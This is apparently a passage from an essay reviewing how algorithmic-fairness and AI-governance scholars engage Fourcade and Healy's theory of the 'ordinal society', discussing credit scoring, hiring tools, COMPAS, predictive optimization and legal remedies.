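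Two other proposals in the thesis come closer to Fourcade and Healy's concern. One lets a ranking system leave two candidates unordered when there is too much uncertainty about them. The other concerns navigation apps, which give all the passing trade to businesses on the shortest route if they send everyone that way. Ferrara and colleagues recommend somewhat longer routes that bring customers to the most neglected businesses. This changes how much a good position is worth, and it compares individual businesses rather than demographic groups. Fairness researchers can therefore change the rewards themselves, although the usual fair-ranking methods only rearrange people within a fixed set of rewards.

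### New inequalities and old ones

Chorev sees a difficulty within the theory. If society has become ordinal in a new way, it should produce new kinds of inequality, but much of Fourcade and Healy's criticism in the book is that digital systems reproduce or magnify the old kinds.

The two claims can both be true. The invented lender's first case has a gap between tiers but none between groups, while its second case has both. The size of each gap matters, and a researcher could measure it. In the second case, 30% of all borrowers are in the low tier, which gives a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Only 0.01 of this lies between the groups, so group membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in who is in the low tier, even though B's members are twice as likely to be there. The rest is variation among people in the same group. A gap that accounts for 5% of the variation can still be a serious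 injustice, but a researcher who studied only the difference between A and B would leave most of the sorting unexplained.

It is hard to do the same calculation for real lenders because their scores are trade secrets. Fourcade and Healy's own description partly supports Chorev. They write that the bottom of the credit scale overlaps greatly with low income, and even more with racially or ethnically dominated groups, while the top overlaps most closely with education. Much of the apparently new inequality may therefore be old inequality of class and race, divided into finer categories.

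In their 2025 reply to Chorev and the other reviewers, Fourcade and Healy qualify their position. They write that whether a classification liberates or oppresses people depends on the algorithm's design and training and on the aims of the organisation using it, not simply on the use of scores. This gives fairness research, which mostly studies design and training, a larger role than their earlier work suggests. But in the same reply they call the hierarchy in these systems "built-in". The two statements are consistent only if ranking people is separate from deciding what each rank brings.

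A public lender could keep them separate. In the first case of the example, it could charge everyone 8.7% and use the low tier only to decide whom to contact before a payment falls due. But a competitor with the same scores could offer the high tier 5.3%. Once those borrowers left, the public lender would have to charge everyone who remained 25%, unless the law stopped the competitor or taxpayers covered the loss.

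## How fairness and AI governance researchers have used the argument

A government would need a law or a subsidy to keep such a public lender in business, and Fourcade and Healy propose neither. Two legal scholars who reviewed *The Ordinal Society* have challenged them on this. Other researchers cite Fourcade and Healy for a single idea and then make their own arguments. Narayanan and several other computer scientists have reached conclusions similar to Fourcade and Healy's without drawing on their work.

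### Viljoen on what is wrong with ranking people

Salomé Viljoen's *Every Relevant Detail*, published in the *Michigan Law Review*, is the more searching of the two reviews. She welcomes the book's emphasis on hierarchy. Most critics of digital technology have worried about how far companies can control what people think and do, and she believes some of them exaggerate that control. Facebook controls its users less tightly than a factory controls its workers, but it reaches three billion people. It didn't force anyone to press the "Like" button that it introduced in 2009. The button let the company count congratulations, and users then asked for more reactions, each of which gave the company a little more information about them. There is little coercion in this, but a critic interested in hierarchy would ask who ends up with more attention, credit or work, which is much closer to what fairness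 researchers study.

Viljoen thinks the book has to establish that ranking is central to life in a computerised society and that it differs from the ways earlier societies put people in order. Fourcade and Healy argue for neither claim directly, though she finds their case largely persuasive. She is not convinced that speculation in meme stocks, which they also discuss, has much to do with ranking.

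Viljoen's biggest doubt concerns the moral conclusion. Fourcade and Healy end by writing that life in the ordinal society "may well be unbearable". Viljoen agrees, but she can't tell why they think so. They describe a society of "rationalized stratification". Stratification means that people hold higher and lower positions with different opportunities, and rationalization means that organisations assign those positions by measurement and rule. Viljoen asks whether the problem is the stratification or the rationalization.

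If the problem is rationalization, people lose something by living inside systems that others designed, even if nobody gets poorer. She writes that they may still be captains of their destiny, but they are "sailing in a bathtub". If the problem is stratification, it concerns who gets loans, jobs and homes. Neither answer fits every case. Unequal results on a dating app are not obviously unjust, because nobody has a right to be as desired as everyone else. But a racial hierarchy is unjust whether or not a computer produced it.

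Viljoen argues that the right legal response depends on the answer. In credit, a lawmaker who objected to rationalization might limit what lenders can record, or give discretion back to loan officers, while one who objected to stratification could leave the scores alone and narrow the gap in prices, for instance by making the invented lender charge both tiers 8.7%. These remedies can also conflict, because strict limits on records would make it harder for a government to find the struggling borrowers it wants to subsidise.

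Fourcade and Healy could reply that the harm comes from the combination, because measurement makes a hierarchy look deserved. They don't make this argument in the book, or propose a remedy. Viljoen sees this as a habit of the whole field, citing Daniel Susser's criticism that scholars of surveillance describe digital systems in critical tones without defending a standard or an alternative. Sociologists may reasonably stop at description, but "unbearable" is a judgement, and a regulator could not tell from the book which rankings to forbid. Fourcade and Healy's later reply to reviewers doesn't explain how to recognise a bad ranking either.

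### Tesla's data and the defence of public planning

Viljoen lists what Tesla could do with the data it collects about how its customers drive. The company could make its cars safer, train self-driving software, or sell general findings about drivers to other firms. It could also set a driver's insurance rate, nudge that driver to be more careful, or keep the records as evidence in case of a liability claim. Only these last three uses depend on information about a particular driver, so eigencapital explains only part of the data's value.

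A law that stopped Tesla from scoring drivers would therefore leave much of its data business untouched. Viljoen does not think this contradicts the book, and it does little to weaken Fourcade and Healy's side of the fairness debate, which is about decisions that affect individuals. Scoring is also hard to separate from other uses of the data in practice, because Tesla needs data from many drivers to work out what ordinary driving looks like before it can call one driver risky.

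Her other disagreement is about planning. The title of Fourcade and Healy's 2017 article alludes to *Seeing Like a State*, in which the anthropologist James Scott described how German officials remade forests to produce more timber. They cleared out the plants and animals that seemed useless, and at first the trees flourished. Later, disease and fire spread more easily, because those plants and animals had helped keep the forest healthy.

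Viljoen finds the comparison with the foresters a bit odd, since they had a plan and nobody planned the ordinal society. She doubts that *U.S. News & World Report* set out to redefine legal education when it ranked law schools. The schools liked seeing their status confirmed, then found that they had to compete on whatever the magazine measured.

The difference between public agencies and private firms matters to Viljoen because she fears that attacks on measurement will discredit both. She argues that only the state may be big enough to counter the largest technology companies, and that its little-noticed work on clean air and safe medicines depends on collecting evidence. Farrell and Fourcade had likened machine learning to bureaucracy, because it classifies people, and to the market, because it allocates things through feedback. Viljoen accepts that agencies and firms may share methods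 but insists that they have different mandates and constraints.

This is a better argument for having public agencies than for trusting their scores. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. Although the agency had a public mandate, its algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and they had no effective way to challenge the result.

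### Antidiscrimination law and groups without names

Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Bringing Society Back In* (2026), a review for the online law journal Jotwell, focuses more on where existing law falls short. American constitutional law offers two partial protections. Equal protection bars the government from intentionally discriminating by race, and due process gives people some right to accurate decisions and appeals. Bloch-Wehba, a technology law scholar, takes from Fourcade and Healy the point that machine learning also creates new classes of people by combining hundreds or thousands of features.

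Suppose a lender charges more to people who changed address twice and shop late at night. They may not know they belong to a group, and no law protects late-night shoppers. A fairness auditor would also have difficulty detecting the group, because auditors can compare error rates only between groups that someone has already named.

Bloch-Wehba adds that much antidiscrimination law addresses the wrong of lumping people together instead of treating them as individuals. A personal score appears to correct that wrong, even when it reproduces old inequalities of race and sex. This is why the law is "an imperfect fit" for individual scoring, though the argument applies less well to insurers that still price openly by sex and age.

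Like Viljoen, Bloch-Wehba notes that Fourcade and Healy may not offer concrete legal tools, but this bothers her less because she values the book for its critical vocabulary. She also warns that rules aimed at one company or one harm, such as bias in hiring, may achieve less than their supporters expect.

### Borrowing the data imperative

For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months studying the people who build credit scoring systems in Nairobi. They cite Fourcade and Healy for the spread of risk scoring into more parts of life and for the data imperative, but take their main argument from other scholars, who study how scientists and engineers make problems solvable. Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that lenders fit their models to the world and also reshape the world to suit their models.

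Mwesigwa and colleagues' material is still relevant to the data imperative. About 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, and default rates on digital loans have reached 40%. Losses on that scale give lenders an obvious commercial reason to look for new data about borrowers, and they have done so. But Mwesigwa and colleagues mention a study at a leading Rwandan telecoms company, which found that records of airtime purchases alone could predict about as well as much more intrusive data. If lenders learned this and still collected everything, the data imperative would explain their behaviour better than profit would.

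*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), which compares fairness research with American lending law, also lists Kiviat's article on insurance scores, *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, among its references. This citation links fairness research to a related body of sociology, but it does not amount to a debate with Fourcade and Healy.

Fourcade has also addressed the subject directly, in the essay with Farrell and in *The Society of Algorithms*, written with Jenna Burrell. Fourcade co-wrote both, so they are not evidence that fairness researchers have taken up the theory. A handful of papers is also too few to establish how often the field cites Fourcade and Healy. But two of the works closest to their argument do not appear to use it.

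### Narayanan's test for COMPAS

Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* cites neither Fourcade nor Healy. Narayanan asks whether courts would be right to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it.

Some objections would remain. Pretrial detention based on risk locks people up for crimes they might commit, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Communities where many people are in jail suffer further harm. Narayanan claims that these objections deserve a debate that the focus on disparities has crowded out, not that they settle the matter.

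The test resembles the argument reconstructed from Fourcade and Healy, since both concern what is still wrong once the bias is removed. But Narayanan is concerned with what the state owes every defendant, including one who is never compared with anybody else, while Fourcade and Healy are concerned with the gap between people in good and bad positions.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a review of papers from the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, found that most of the papers about fairness examined unequal outcomes between social groups. This supports Narayanan's description of the field at the time. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, suggests that researchers focused on disparities because they are mathematically tractable, existing statutes address them, the public quickly sees why they are wrong, and companies found them less threatening than calls for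 deeper reform.

### Hiring tools that may not work

Narayanan's hiring case comes closer to the theory of stratification. Some employers use software that scores applicants' personalities from recorded video interviews or from games, such as one that measures how long a person waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested the video tool Retorio, it gave the same interview a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

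Narayanan argues that such a hiring tool would demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, even if it treated every race and sex alike. Employers use these tools mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. Lower-income workers therefore bear most of the harm. This disparity would not show up under any standard fairness definition, because each one covers only a single system and the people it scores.

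This fits Fourcade and Healy's claim that a ranking can stratify people even when the analysis behind it is spurious. The extent of the stratification depends on how many employers make the same mistake. Suppose ten employers each let one applicant in five through. If their tools make unrelated random errors, an applicant has an 89% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If all ten buy the same tool and it always gives an applicant the same score, the chance is 20%. An auditor who visited only one employer would find a 20% pass rate in both cases.

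### Reforming algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan proposes that researchers study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation that sets goals, the software and staff that apply them, and the people affected. Kentucky's introduction of risk assessment for bail illustrates why. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

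Some reforms would change what people receive at a given rank. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, an agency can do more good by helping additional people than by paying for a better model to choose whom to help. Helping additional people would add places, which the usual fair-ranking methods do not do.

Another example concerns the score at which a judge should detain someone. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Courts that accepted this conclusion could keep ranking defendants but would lose their grounds for jailing those ranked highest. Fourcade and Healy's theory gives good reasons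 to support both reforms.

The argument gives less support to Narayanan's other proposals, such as clearer goals, better explanations and appeals that work. These would have helped the Dutch parents a great deal. But Fourcade and Healy wrote in 2017 about tools that extend the market's reach into people's lives, and improving one organisation at a time does not address that. A lender, a landlord and an employer could all refuse the same person, even if each gave a courteous explanation.

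A well-run appeals process might even make a low rank seem more deserved, which Fourcade and Healy would consider a drawback. Narayanan acknowledges the related worry that small improvements delay larger ones, but says it is hard to test. Researchers could at least test the effect of appeals by asking rejected applicants with and without a right of appeal whether they think they deserved to be rejected.

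### Accurate predictions and legitimate decisions

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) ask whether a system should be used at all before asking how it treats different groups. They point out that making facial analysis equally accurate for every race does not address the fear that a government will use it for oppression. They also object to arbitrary rules, such as a coach choosing runners by the colour of their sneakers. Credit scoring is harder to criticise as arbitrary, because a score that predicts default serves the lender's purpose.

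Narayanan and Barocas also worked with Wang and colleagues on *Against Predictive Optimization*, whose February 2023 draft does not list Fourcade and Healy in its references. They use "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future as the basis for a decision about them. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they studied eight systems closely, including COMPAS and the online lender Upstart. They found concrete or partial evidence of seven flaws in all eight. Some flaws concern the predictions, as when developers train a model on one population and use it on another. Others concern appeals, or people who change their behaviour to get a better score. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception.

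Wang and colleagues identify one flaw that closely matches the feedback Rona-Tas described in credit. They argue that a good prediction can still lead to a bad decision, because a court that sets higher bail when it predicts a crime may make that crime more likely.

Wang and colleagues also imagine a state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a driving test and a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so some families move to richer areas to improve their children's chances. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, while classmates bully those who fail. This closely resembles the economy of moral judgment, although an invented example cannot show that it happens.

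Wang and colleagues set out to show that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", and much of their case rests on predictions being worse than developers claim. Fourcade and Healy's argument also applies to accurate predictions. Even if West Dakota's model were always right, the teenagers who failed would still have no licence, and their classmates would have more reason to look down on them.
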